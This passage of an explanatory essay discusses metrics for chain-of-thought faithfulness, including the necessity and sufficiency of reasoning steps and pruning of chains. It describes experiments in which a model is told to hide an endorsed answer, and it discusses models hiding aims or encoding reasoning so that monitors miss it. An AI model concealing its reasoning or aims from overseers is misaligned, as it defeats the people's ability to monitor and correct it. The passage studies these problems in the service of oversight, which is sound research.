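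To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, said an expert endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. On MATH, the answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent, while the whole-chain score stayed at about 17 per cent. An undisclosed outline of the reasoning raised the whole-chain score instead, from 17.7 to 18.9 per cent on MATH and from 26.0 to 32.8 per cent on questions that combine several facts. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency on MATH from 35.6 to 17.7 per cent.

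Across the models and problem sets, more unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to correctness. Training to reduce both had mixed results. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's unfaithfulness rose from 17.3 per cent to 18.3 per cent with this training, and to 19.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

The score can miss rationalisation. Both D₁ and D₂ take the question as given, so they leave out the direct route from question to answer. In the recall case, the question already settles the answer, so both are zero for the answer and the ratio is undefined. The written steps still depend on one another in the proper order, so the whole chain could score as highly faithful without having affected the answer. The score also doesn't show which method a model used in the double computation, because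 either method makes the answer certain and the other then adds almost nothing to D₁.

### Different purposes

To explain one answer, we need to know how the model produced it on that occasion. Another route to the same answer is irrelevant if the model didn't use it, and an accurate report of the model's process is a good explanation even if writing the report had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that an account can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it from textbook medicine. The justification would help a doctor check that diagnosis, but the doctor would learn little from it about whether the model will be right about the next patient, and it could hide a systematic error.

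Overseeing a model is different because the overseer also cares what the model could do next. A model with a working backup can reach the same result without writing anything, so it is reasonable for a test to penalise that ability here. Necessity isn't enough, since the coded chain and the chain with an omission both pass, so the overseer also needs the text to disclose the key factors. Partial disclosure can still help a monitor if the model writes down some of a harmful plan.

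Barez and colleagues defend asking models for faithfulness even though people rationalise too. They argue that in critical fields we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in a way that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts.

When shortening chains, all that matters is whether a shorter version works as well, even if the text isn't true. Necessity and sufficiency are both useful here for ranking text. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scores individual tokens for both. In a problem where someone buys 30 items at $4 each, the numbers scored higher on necessity, while words about buying and spending scored higher on sufficiency. Combining the scores kept both the calculation and the phrase "spends $120".

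Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after they removed the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps. They then trained a smaller model on 300 chains pruned in this way. Its average chain on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third (they report 66 per cent), and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. When the aim is shorter chains, a report that doesn't affect the answer is waste even if it is true, so pruning could remove the text that someone trying to explain the answer would most want to read.
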